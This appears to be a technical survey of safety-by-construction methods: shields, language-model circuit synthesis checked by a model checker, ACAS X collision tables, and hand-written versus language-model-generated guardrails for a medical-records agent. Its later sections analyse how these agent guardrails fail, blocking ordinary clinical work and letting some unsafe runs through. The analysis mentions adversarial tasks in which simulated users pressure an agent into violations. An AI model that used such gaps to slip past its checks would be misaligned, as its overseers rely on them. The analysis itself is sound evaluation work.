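| Maze with traps, side 20 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Intercepting a robot, side 16 | timed out | 4,601 s |

Where the results give sizes for both methods, the largest model that the divided shields handled is about five times the size of the largest that a single shield handled, while the paper's abstract claims environments two orders of magnitude larger than before. The measured gain is still useful, but someone has to find a valid division, whose parts together cover every state. The guarantee also depends on the model containing every move the real environment can make.

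Combining shields can also leave the agent with no action to take, because two shields may each allow safe actions but have none in common. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* addresses this problem for robots that discover obstacles as they move. The robot sees a square area, which the coarsest version of the method divides into 400 cells. Any set of cells may be blocked, so covering every case would take 2^400 shields. The method instead computes 400 shields in advance, one for each cell. At run time, it combines the shields for the blocked cells and then removes every action that could lead to a dead end.

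Preparation took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Adapting the shield took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step on average. Computing a new shield each time was up to five times slower. The obstacles have to stand still, and the shield treats everything beyond the robot's view as a wall. In simulation, the robot sometimes got stuck. The simulated robot moves in steps of 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would often have to wait for the shield to adapt.

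### A language model proposes and a model checker decides

All these methods compute a machine that is correct by construction. *Natural Synthesis* instead uses a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem at length before answering) to write the circuit and a model checker to determine whether it is correct.

The reasoning model receives the LTL specification and writes a circuit in Verilog, a standard hardware design language. If the model checker finds a run that breaks a rule, the reasoning model receives it as a counterexample and repairs the circuit. In the experiments, this happened at most twice. Some specifications are unrealizable, meaning that no circuit can satisfy them for every possible input. For these, the reasoning model must write a circuit that acts as the environment and makes every possible system violate the specification. The model checker verifies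 this circuit too.

One of the problems asks for a detector that signals when each of 27 clients has reported at least once since the last signal. The detector has to remember which clients have reported, which gives 2^27, or about 134 million, combinations. The Verilog solution takes only a few lines. It stores one bit per client, turns that bit on when the client reports, and, when all the bits are on, sends the signal and then clears them. The reasoning model never has to list the combinations. For the same reason, the researchers gave it the specification in its compact original form instead of first translating it into an automaton.

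The test set was all 1,586 LTL problems from SYNTCOMP 2025. In the competition itself, the winning tool, ltlsynt, had solved 1,297 and the earlier version of SemML 1,295. (Křetínský and colleagues attribute SemML's second place to an easily fixed crash on new problems.) The reasoning models solved more:

| Model | First attempt | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
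| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |

GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the problems, while the best dedicated tool in the competition solved 82%. Its success depended heavily on reasoning. With reasoning switched off, it solved only 123 problems on the first attempt, and with a low reasoning budget it solved 911.

Its lead over dedicated tools is smaller if the comparison includes SemML 2.0. Křetínský and colleagues report that the new version produced circuits for 1,375 problems, and for 1,392 in a faster mode that gives larger circuits. ltlsynt produced them for 1,213 in the same test. The time limits and machines differed from those in the competition, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but it is probably closer to 80 or 90 problems than to 170.

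The competition problems are public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. The researchers removed names and comments, which makes the problems harder to recognize, though not impossible. The model checker would still reject a wrong circuit, but memorization could make the success rate higher on these problems than on new rules.

A circuit that passes verification has the same kind of guarantee as one from a synthesis algorithm, because the proof doesn't depend on how the circuit was produced. This makes the approach attractive for monitors, but the competition requires complete circuits. For a shield, the specification would also have to include minimum interference.

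### Why an earlier test found the opposite

Two months earlier, *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) had found that dedicated tools were clearly better at this task. GPT-5 solved 229 of the 433 problems that the competition marks as realizable (53%), while ltlsynt produced circuits for 396 of them. *Natural Synthesis* lists GPT-5's result as 229 of 1,586, which would be 14%, but the test included only those 433 problems.

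To test what a language model can do on its own, Egolf and colleagues gave GPT-5 one attempt per problem at medium reasoning effort, with an output limit of 16,384 tokens, 10 minutes for writing and checking together, and no counterexamples. It solved 229 problems when writing in SMV, the model checker's own input language. They also had it write in other languages, including a format that lists single logic gates and is more laborious to write. In that format it solved 150 problems, and 145 of its 343 answers contained syntax errors.

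They gave a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, the same prompt repeatedly for 10 minutes. This was evidently a weak substitute for using a better model. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 50 problems in SMV, all of which ltlsynt also solved, and it needed 135 attempts on one problem.

The missing counterexamples explain only a small part of the gap between the two studies. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 solved 1,287 of the 1,586 problems on its first attempt, and at the highest effort two rounds of repair solved only 75 more. Counterexamples helped Gemini more, adding 162 solved problems. Most of the difference presumably comes from the newer model and the use of Verilog, but neither study varied one while holding the other fixed.

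Dedicated tools remain much faster on the problems they can solve. ltlsynt took 4.6 seconds on average when it succeeded, compared with 107 seconds for GPT-5 in SMV. GPT-5.5 took about 4 minutes per call on a hard problem. The extra time hardly matters for a monitor that someone builds once and then runs for years.

### Where the difficulty went

Checking a finished circuit is much easier in the worst case than synthesizing one. The memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the circuit and the specification, though its running time can still be exponential. *Natural Synthesis* gave the model checker 10 minutes per check and split the specifications into parts to help it. A significant fraction of the problems still went unsolved because checking timed out, so some of those circuits may well be correct.

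Egolf and colleagues' results show how large this share can be. Of GPT-5's 204 failures in SMV, 72 ran out of tokens and 51 had syntax errors. The model checker found only 40 circuits that broke the specification. It timed out on the other 41, and did so again when rerun for 10 minutes. The checker also timed out on 42 of ltlsynt's circuits, but this matters little because ltlsynt's algorithm already guarantees the result. A language model's circuit has no guarantee until the check succeeds, so an engineer who needs a guarantee can't use the circuit before then.

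Checking becomes harder still when a design has to work for any number of components. An engineer would rather have one detector for n clients than separate ones for 27 and 28. Synthesizing and checking such designs are both undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle every case. The researchers extracted 57 specifications of this kind from the competition problems and asked the models for general designs. They checked each design for particular values of n, up to the largest value in the competition. With the help of counterexamples, Gemini solved 38.3 of the 57 and GPT-5.5 solved 35.7, averaged over three runs. When the task was only to write a circuit for the largest n, Gemini solved 38.3 and GPT-5.5 solved 41.0, while the two best dedicated tools from the competition solved 19 each.

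So general designs are only slightly harder for the models to write, if at all. But "solved" is a weaker claim here, because a detector that passes for every tested value up to 27 clients is proven correct at each of those sizes but not at 28. A person could probably write a general proof for something as simple as the detector, but a complicated arbiter might contain a mistake that appears only at an untested size.

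The third difficulty is the specification itself. For the same 57 problems, the researchers wrote descriptions in ordinary English, with n set to its largest value, and had Gemini translate them into formal specifications. They then tried to prove each translation equivalent to the original formal version. These are the averages over three runs:

| Result of the translation | Specifications (of 57) |
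|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 9.3 |
| Proved different from the reference | 8.7 |
| Equivalence check timed out after 30 minutes | 26.3 |
| Still not valid syntax after three attempts | 12.7 |

About half of the translations for which the check gave an answer were different. The researchers point out that some of these may be acceptable readings of an ambiguous description. The largest group is the translations for which the check timed out, so nobody knows whether they are different. The specifications were deliberately hard, and simpler rules would probably give fewer timeouts.

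The circuits were better than the translations. Of the 57 circuits, 30 provably satisfied the reference specification when Gemini worked from its own translation, and 31.7 did when it went straight from English to Verilog. It sometimes wrote a correct circuit from a translation with broken syntax, so it had apparently interpreted the description correctly but made errors in the formal language. Asking it to repair the syntax could change the meaning, so the researchers used the first version of each translation to build the circuits.

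Without the translation, however, the model checker would have nothing to check the circuit against. On average, 33.7 circuits satisfied Gemini's own translation, but only 25.7 also satisfied the reference. The other 8 were proved to meet the translated specification but not the intended one. The researchers could count these cases because they had the reference. A hospital that asks a language model to formalize its rules for access to patient records usually has only the rules in English, so it could not make the same comparison.

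## An aircraft collision-avoidance logic computed by optimization

Reactive synthesis searches for a machine that obeys its rules whatever happens. Usually no such machine can protect an airliner from mid-air collisions, because the other aircraft may climb or turn into its path at the last moment. If the system alerted pilots whenever a collision was conceivable, they would soon stop trusting it, so designers have to trade collision risk against the number of alerts. Engineers built this trade-off into a large collection of hand-written rules for TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which large airliners have carried since the 1990s. Its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), instead uses a table of numbers that an algorithm computes from a model of how aircraft behave and a list of penalties.

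Both systems work independently of air traffic control and serve as a last resort when it has failed to keep aircraft apart. They recommend a correction, such as "climb", and the pilots have to fly it.

### How TCAS II chooses an alert

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS II chooses a maneuver. The system extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and estimates how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If both the time and the distance are small, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilots respond after 5 seconds and accelerate at 0.25 g. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest maneuver in that direction that gives enough.

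Many more rules deal with sensor errors, slow pilots, several aircraft at once, and when to strengthen or reverse an alert. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, one crew received an alert to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended, as an air traffic controller had instructed, and the aircraft collided. Reversing the other crew's alert would have prevented the collision, but the rules didn't allow it. Engineers later modified the rules for that situation.

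Such revisions are slow because changing one rule can affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. For version 7.1, European and American monitoring led to two change proposals. MIT Lincoln Laboratory then produced a 74-page study to show that upgrading was safer than keeping the old version.

TCAS II works well as a safety net. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by ACAS X developers, cites estimates that TCAS II cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it and about 62 if both have it and the pilots comply. Its weakness is unnecessary alerts. About half of the alerts recorded in the United States over several years came from aircraft that were deliberately passing each other 500 feet apart in altitude, in good visibility.

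### Costs in place of rules

The ACAS X designers started from a Markov decision process, a model in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the action taken. In the airliner version, ACAS Xa, five variables describe a situation: the altitude difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the current alert. The designers divided each numerical variable into steps to make the number of situations finite.

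The model gives the probability of each next situation. It treats the pilots' response delay as random and draws the other aircraft's accelerations from a bell curve. The designers then assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and a small penalty to issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert.

For a situation s and an action a, the expected cost is

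Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′),

where c is the immediate cost, the sum runs over the possible next situations s′, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available there. The formula refers to later situations, so the algorithm starts at the moment of closest approach, where the costs are known, and works backwards. This is called dynamic programming.

A toy version has two steps to go. Altitude comes in levels, and the aircraft collide if they are on the same level at the end. A collision costs 1,000 and a new alert costs 10, while continuing an alert is free. Without an alert, the aircraft moves up a level with probability 1/4, down a level with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays. After "climb", it moves up with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays, because the pilots were slow. With one step left and no alert in force, the expected costs are:

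| Levels above the other aircraft | No alert | Climb | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 250 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 500 | 210 | 210 |

Now suppose the aircraft is two levels above the other with two steps left. "Climb" has a cost of 10. Waiting has an expected cost of 1/4 × 10 = 2.5, because only a drop to level 1 would make an alert necessary, and an alert would still work there. Waiting is therefore the best action. If the calculation ignored the chance to alert later, the collision risk from waiting would be 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 16, for an expected cost of 62.5, and the logic would alert at once. This kind of reasoning could cause many unnecessary alerts.

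At level 1 with two steps left, waiting has an expected penalty of 1/2 × 10 + 1/4 × 210 = 57.5, so the table's entry is "climb". But this result depends on the chosen penalties. If the penalty for an alert were 240 instead of 10, waiting would have an expected penalty of 230 and would be selected, although it carries a 5% risk of collision and climbing carries none. The table would still be optimal for those penalties, but the penalties would be badly chosen.

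The situation has to include the alert in force because reversing an alert carries its own penalty. Suppose this penalty is 30 and the aircraft is one level below the other with one step left. If no alert is in force, "descend" has a penalty of 10. If "climb" is in force, switching to "descend" has a penalty of 30, but continuing to climb has a penalty of 800. The table therefore contains the reversal that was missing over Überlingen, although nobody wrote a rule for it.

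The real calculation covers up to 10 million situations. In 2012 it took about 10 minutes on one processor thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. The calculation is this small because the designers summarized all horizontal movement in one variable, the time until horizontal separation is lost. Separate variables for distance, direction and speed would cause the state-space explosion that limits synthesis.

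### Using the table in flight

Once per second, ACAS X estimates the current situation and looks up the cost of each possible alert. The sensors are imprecise, so the estimate is a set of possible situations, each with a probability, and the system averages the costs over them, weighted by probability. When a situation falls between entries in the table, the system interpolates between the neighboring ones.

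In the toy example with one step left, suppose the aircraft is one level above the other with probability 0.8 and one level below with probability 0.2. "Climb" then has an expected cost of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 810 = 170, less than the 250 for no alert. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the expected cost of "climb" is 330, and giving no alert is better. An alert in the wrong direction is worse than none, so waiting for another measurement can be better than alerting immediately.

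Similarly, when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, the optimized table often delays the alert until it is clearer which will end up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

Some requirements were hard to express in the model, so the designers added them as penalties during lookup. For example, these penalties discourage descents near the ground and stop two aircraft from choosing incompatible maneuvers.

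### Fewer collisions and fewer alerts in simulation

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared a development version of ACAS X with TCAS II on the same simulated encounters. Their safety measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It was 0.0896 for TCAS II and 0.0480 for ACAS X, a reduction of 46%. (The paper gives the improvement as 47% in one place and 54% in another. The second figure is probably a slip, since 54% is the share of the risk that remains.)

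These are the numbers of alerts in three kinds of encounter that are normally safe:

| Encounter | TCAS II | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Planned 500-foot vertical separation | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Planned 1,000-foot vertical separation | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

The paper reports a 40% overall reduction in alerts, but the counts in its chart imply a reduction of about a third. Either would be a large improvement. The developers ran this comparison themselves. They also kept changing the logic afterwards, so the numbers don't describe the version airlines can now buy.

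The result for parallel approaches is the most informative, because ACAS X did worse there than the hand-written rules. The optimization model didn't include such approaches. If the model treats an aircraft approaching its own runway as one that may swerve at random, then an alert is the correct action under that model.

### The model, the costs and 15 months of tuning

People had to supply the model, and its mistakes carry over into the table. In a simplified version that assumed pilots always take exactly 5 seconds to respond, the best action with less than 5 seconds left before a possible collision was to give no alert, because under that assumption an alert could not help. Real pilots sometimes respond faster. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer when pilots don't respond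 as assumed. They replaced the fixed response with a range of possible ones.

Testing the table required a second, more detailed model, which generates realistic encounters from radar recordings. According to Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), an early model of this kind used 1,683 encounters from 12 radar sites, while theirs used 427,367 from 134 sites. Near mid-air collisions are so rare that even this many encounters are too few to estimate the risk by plain simulation. If one encounter in a billion ends in a near mid-air collision, a reliable estimate takes billions of simulated encounters. The testers therefore simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur and correct the estimate for this. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a separate program, trained by reinforcement learning to search for likely failures of ACAS X prototypes.

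The penalties used in the optimization were the hardest part to get right, because no one knows in advance how many unnecessary alerts a small gain in safety is worth. The team computed a table, simulated it, had experts examine the results, changed the logic and started again. According to Katz and colleagues, this process took 15 months, and the team made some changes by hand and others with an automated search. The team also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft. A nine-month trial on flights across the United States then revealed further problems, including some in the software that tracks other aircraft.

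The algorithm automated a step that takes minutes, but the work around it still took years. Automating that step is useful because an engineer who wants fewer alerts of one kind can adjust a penalty and recompute the whole table, instead of guessing which of many rules to edit. Manufacturers can install the new table without rewriting their code, but every new table has to go through the simulations again.

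### What a proof adds

Dynamic programming guarantees the lowest expected cost within the model, apart from error introduced by the grid, but not that the aircraft will stay apart. Proving that an alert is safe requires explicit assumptions about how both aircraft move, which are then used to derive the positions from which the alert is safe.

A simple case takes only a few lines. Suppose that both aircraft are level, the other one stays level, and the pilots respond to "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" as TCAS II assumes. They wait 5 seconds, accelerate upwards at 8 feet per second squared, and then climb at a steady 25 feet per second. Reaching that speed takes about 3 seconds and costs about 39 feet compared with climbing at full speed from the start. After t seconds, with t above about 8, they have gained 25(t − 5) − 39 feet. If the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally after t seconds,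 the alert keeps them at least 100 feet apart vertically as long as the initial height above the other aircraft is at least

100 − [25(t − 5) − 39] = 264 − 25t feet.

With 10 seconds left, the aircraft must already be 14 feet higher. With 12 seconds left, it may start up to 36 feet lower.

Engineers can compare a formula like this with every entry in the table that recommends that climb. Someone has to examine each disagreement, because the table may still be right. Every other action may have been worse, or the system may be able to issue a stronger alert a second later. Agreement at every entry isn't complete proof, because the system interpolates between entries and applies further adjustments in flight.

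The assumption that the other aircraft stays level is also strong. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions, like the environment in the safety games used to compute shields. Its proofs cover more behavior, but they still apply to a mathematical model of ACAS X and not to the installed software.

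### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also recommends turns, because these aircraft often can't climb or descend fast enough. Its horizontal logic uses seven variables: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the current alert. The five possible outputs are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict". A table of seven variables is large, and it has to fit into the aircraft's computer.

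Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's costs. A network stores weights instead of every entry, so it can be much smaller, but it only approximates the table. Where two actions have nearly equal costs, a small error can change which one the system chooses. Testing a large sample of situations can't rule out a serious error in an untested one.

These networks were among the first applications of neural network verification, which uses formal methods to check a property for every input in a chosen range. For example, Katz and colleagues describe checking that a network always recommends an upward maneuver when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below. In many networks, each unit either passes on a value or outputs zero. A verifier can treat each combination of active units as a separate, simpler problem, but n units can give 2^n combinations,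 so large networks may take too long to check.

People also have to choose the property and the range to check. In Katz and colleagues' example, a network could pass and still recommend a climb too weak to prevent a collision. Checking the network alone also does not show whether a series of its recommendations keeps two moving aircraft apart. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) instead compresses the table into a decision structure that shares its repeated parts.

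### Certification and use

RTCA, the US body that writes aviation equipment standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS II in September 2018. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its equipment standard for ACAS Xa in February 2020 and stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), an FAA presentation, reports that no manufacturer had applied for ACAS Xa certification under that standard as of September 2023. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) dates international acceptance to November 2022 and approval for European airspace to March 2025. The International Federation of Airworthiness says ACAS Xa is in service and replaces TCAS II when airlines renew their cockpit electronics.

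US rules still accept either TCAS or ACAS X. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked the FAA in February 2026 to require ACAS X on new aircraft and retrofits on older ones. It also asked whether ACAS Xa could safely give alerts at lower altitudes, where the system suppresses them. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended in the accident, so a better table alone might not have prevented it.

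The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act* (2026), a House bill, would set up a committee to make recommendations on requiring ACAS Xa. The NTSB objected that this falls short of its request. Walsh's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026) reports that House and Senate negotiators agreed in November on requirements for equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts. ACAS X can use those broadcasts, but a mandate to receive them doesn't require an airline to replace TCAS II.

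## Hospital-record rules coded by hand and by a language model

Shields and collision-avoidance tables start from precise inputs, such as formulas or a list of penalties, but a hospital's rules about patient records are usually written in English, and someone has to turn them into checks. Two research groups did this with the same set of rules, one by hand and the other with language models.

Both used MedAgentBench, a test with 300 tasks for AI agents that work with electronic medical records. The agents look up patients, record measurements, and order medications and other services. The test came without a safety policy, so Hong and colleagues created one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools. The other 38 came from sampling, merging and splitting the thousands of candidates produced by the automated hazard analysis. No medical expert took part,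 so a hospital might well choose different rules from these 88.

### Twenty-three checks written by hand

Hong and colleagues judged 31 of the 88 requirements out of scope, for example because the agent's tools made them impossible to follow. They judged that code could enforce 34 of the remaining 57. The rest concerned things like tone or made-up information, which code can't reliably recognize. They wrote checks for 23 of the 34. Of the other 11, the benchmark already enforced one, and ten required medical knowledge the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for different medications.

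The checks run in the server that connects the agent to the records. Before the server accepts a new entry, for example, it checks that the patient is in the database. If a check fails, the server rejects the request and returns the reason to the agent.

The researchers tested an agent based on GPT-5 in three set-ups. When the agent wrote its own web requests to the database, 39% of runs broke at least one of the 23 rules. The share fell to 23% when the agent used eight ready-made tools, and to zero when the checks were added to those tools. On 50 adversarial tasks, in which a simulated user tried to talk the agent into a violation, the figures were 78%, 62% and zero. The zeros were guaranteed because the same checks define a violation and prevent it, so the effect on ordinary work is more informative. The agent solved 64% of the original tasks with web requests, 59% with the tools alone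 and 67% with the tools and checks. Only the difference between 59% and 67% was statistically significant, but there is no sign that the checks hindered the agent.

### From the policy document to Cedar rules

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, gave the same policy to a set of language models. Autoformalization is machine translation from ordinary language into a formal one. The formal language here is Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing authorization rules. A Cedar rule permits or forbids a request depending on who makes it, what it would do and what it would act on. A "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule.

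The pipeline has five stages:

1. A program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and generates a schema, a list of the actions and data fields that rules may mention.
2. Gemini 3 Pro receives the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy, and writes candidate rules.
3. A "hard critic", which is ordinary checking software for Cedar, looks for syntax errors, unknown fields, rules without any effect and rules that contradict each other. Gemini gets up to three chances to fix such errors.
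4. A "soft critic", made of two calls to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the rules with the English text and grades them against a list of criteria. Its comments also go back to the generator.
5. When the agent is running, a Cedar engine outside the agent evaluates each tool call. If the engine itself fails, the call is blocked.

Mondl and colleagues call the resulting policies formally verified. That verification, in the third stage, establishes that the rules are well formed and consistent. The rules are compared with the English only in the fourth stage, which relies on a language model's judgment.

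The published policy contains 39 blocking rules, of which only 19 come from the policy text, according to their annotations. Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed the other 20 from Hong and colleagues' hand-built server. Mondl and colleagues explain that these 20 could not be derived from the text alone and that they added them to make the comparison fair. Still, about half of the automatically generated policy was translated from hand-written code.

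### One rule in words and in code

Rule 5.1 of the policy forbids any change to a patient's record unless the user has explicitly confirmed its exact content. Simplified, the Cedar version is:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
    isWrite(tool) &&
    !(session.pending_write_confirmed == true)
};
```

Here, `isWrite` stands for a list of the four tools that add entries to the record. Cedar doesn't remember earlier requests, so it can't determine by itself whether the user has confirmed anything. A separate program reads the conversation and sets the flag `pending_write_confirmed` to true when the agent has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user's latest message confirms.

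The English policy requires the user to confirm the content of the entry, but the flag records that the user confirmed the patient's identity. If a doctor confirms the right patient and the agent then orders ten times the intended dose, rule 5.1 allows the order. Rule 2.4, on restating the patient's identity, uses the same flag, which is probably too strict for that rule. The policy seems to accept a name with a date of birth, while the flag also requires the record number.

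Other flags depend on keywords. For example, the user must confirm that allergies were checked before the agent orders a medication. The program infers this confirmation from words such as "checked", "verified" or "none" in an earlier message, although "none" could be the answer to another question.

The translation also settled points that the English policy left open. "Retrieve only what's needed" became a ban on requesting more than 50 results at once, a limit that the hand-built server doesn't have. The policy lets an agent repeat a failed entry if it can confirm that the first attempt had no effect. The Cedar rule forbids repeating a failed entry at all, because the recorded runs contained no sign of that confirmation. These choices may be sensible, but a hospital would probably want to make them itself.

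### Coverage or over-blocking

Mondl and colleagues didn't run an agent under their rules. They replayed recorded runs from the three set-ups and counted those in which Cedar would have blocked something:

| Tasks | Set-up | Broke a hand-coded rule | Blocked by Cedar | Blocked, among runs that attempted a write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Web requests | 39% | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Original | Tools | 23% | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
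| Original | Tools and checks | 0% | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Web requests | 78% | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial | Tools | 62% | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial | Tools and checks | 0% | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

They interpret the high block rates as a sign of broader coverage. If so, the runs that passed the hand-coded checks but failed the Cedar rules violated parts of the policy that the hand-coded checks don't cover.

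The Cedar rules blocked 352 of the 358 runs that attempted to write to a record, but a single rule against all writing would have blocked all 358. We can't tell a thorough policy from a useless one by its block rate unless someone also determines which of the blocked actions were wrong. The original 300 tasks are ordinary clinical work, and none is meant to provoke a violation.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how many successful runs Cedar would have interrupted. With the hand-written checks in place, the agent solved 67% of the 300 original tasks, or about 201. Cedar left only 133 of the 300 runs untouched. If the replayed runs are the ones that Hong and colleagues scored, at least 68 successful runs, about a third of all successes, contained a call that Cedar would have blocked. Some of these calls may have broken a rule that nobody had coded by hand, and the agent might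 have found another way after a refusal. Finding out would take a live test, but Mondl and colleagues chose to measure enforcement instead of usefulness. They warn that developers may switch off protections that are too restrictive.

Rules 2.4 and 5.1 fired most often, with 416 blocks each. Both cover the same four tools and read the same flag, so they almost certainly blocked the same 416 calls. The agents may often have failed to ask for confirmation, although the policy in their instructions required it. Or they may have asked, and the program that sets the flag didn't recognize it. The hand-built server has a special tool for obtaining confirmation, so in those runs the program has to recognize the tool's exchange with the user. Mondl and colleagues don't break the counts down by set-up, so either explanation is possible.

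Rule 6.3 comes next, with 346 blocks. The English version requires the agent to stop after a tool error, report the failure and propose safe next steps, while the Cedar version forbids every tool call as long as the last one ended in an error. If the replay counts refusals by the hand-written checks as tool errors, rule 6.3 blocks the corrected attempts that Hong and colleagues suggest may have raised the agent's success rate. That could explain many of the blocks in runs that already had the hand-written checks.

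Rule 6.3 and the 50-result limit also apply to reads. This is probably why Cedar blocked 198 runs that never attempted a write, although the paper describes such runs as impossible to block.

Two of the rules together make some harmless orders nearly impossible. Rule 5.5, from the policy, forbids marking an order as urgent unless the user asked for it. A rule copied from the hand-built server requires any priority given on a service order to be "stat", the medical term for immediate. A routine order can satisfy both rules only by leaving the priority out. The copied rule blocked 280 calls. The hard critic's search for contradictions might not catch this problem, since the two rules are logically consistent.

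The generated policy also failed to block some unsafe runs. Mondl and colleagues write that Cedar's block rate is consistently higher than the rate of unsafe runs, but it is lower when the agent writes its own web requests. On the original tasks, the hand-coded checks marked about 117 of these runs as unsafe and Cedar blocked 91, so it let through at least 26 of them. (Hong and colleagues also count a run as unsafe if the agent can't supply information that a check needs, so some of the 26 may be harmless.) Many of the Cedar rules name specific tools, which an agent that writes its own web requests doesn't use. Cedar normally denies any request that no rule permits, as *RAISE* (2026), a study of training models to write Cedar, explains. The generated policy instead starts with a rule that permits everything, so any request that the other rules don't cover goes through.

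It is unclear whether the generated policy even covers more of the text. Its 19 text-based rules address 17 numbered items in the text, and Mondl and colleagues don't report how many of the 88 requirements these items contain. Hong and colleagues counted only 11 enforceable requirements left to add, ten of which need medical knowledge. Any larger gain would have to come from replacing vague requirements with stricter ones, like the limit of 50 results.

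### When hand-written checks are enough

Writing the checks by hand isn't much work for an agent with a narrow job. In Hong and colleagues' three benchmarks, code could enforce 74% of the requirements, and simple checks were enough for 95% of those. Code could enforce the smallest share of the medical policy, 34 of 57 requirements, compared with 42 of 51 for airline customer service and 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant. All five requirements that needed more complicated methods, such as tracking the order of actions, were medical.

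Task success did not fall in the other two benchmarks either. With the checks, the airline agent's success rate rose from 36% to 48% using GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% using GPT-5, but neither change was statistically significant. The in-car assistant's success rate rose significantly, from 59% to 72%.

The larger obstacle is often that nobody has written a rule precise enough to code. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. In 61%, the agent receives no safety requirements, and in another 24% it receives only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", with no definition of the term. Only 9% contain requirements that someone could check against the agent's actions. Companies may be more careful than benchmark designers, but if a rule says only "unsafe", a language model has to supply the definition before it can code the rule.

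Automation makes the most sense when there are many rules to write. *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces rules for agents at the level of the operating system, used language models to translate 607 policies in 34 minutes, at $0.028 per policy, compared with an estimated $11 for a rule written by an engineer. At those rates, automation would save only about $250 on 23 hospital rules. The saving would matter for thousands of rules, but so would the cost of checking them. All 607 translations compiled, but a translation can compile and still be wrong, so the researchers had two model-based agents cross-check all of them and people review a random 100.

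Translation is also harder when the source is less tidy than a numbered policy. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, used design documents from real company projects. They call the distance between a written rule and a working one the "policy-to-practice gap". Security engineers made reference lists of the rules in the documents. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the listed rules for a human-resources application and 19% for a security operations center. The other models found less than 18%. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

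Kholkar and Ahuja's system then puts the rules into a prompt for a language model that judges each input and output, so the enforcement isn't deterministic either. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy was between 68% and 73%. Engineers reviewed both generated policies and deployed them after minimal changes, which is somewhat surprising given how many rules the models had missed. Missing rules are harder to catch in review than wrong ones, because the reviewer has to think of them unprompted.

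### Three other ways to use a model's rules

In *AGENTSPEC*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a family member, the system asks the user first. They wrote rules by hand and then had o1 write rules from descriptions and examples. The hand-written rules stopped every hazardous task for a simulated household robot and lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 59% to 54%.

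Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for o1's household rules, but the two labels may be swapped. Recall is the share of dangerous cases caught, and the paper also gives 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which matches 215 of the 225 test cases. If the labels are correct, the rules missed 29% of the dangerous cases. If they are swapped, the rules missed about 4%, and 29% of their alarms were false.

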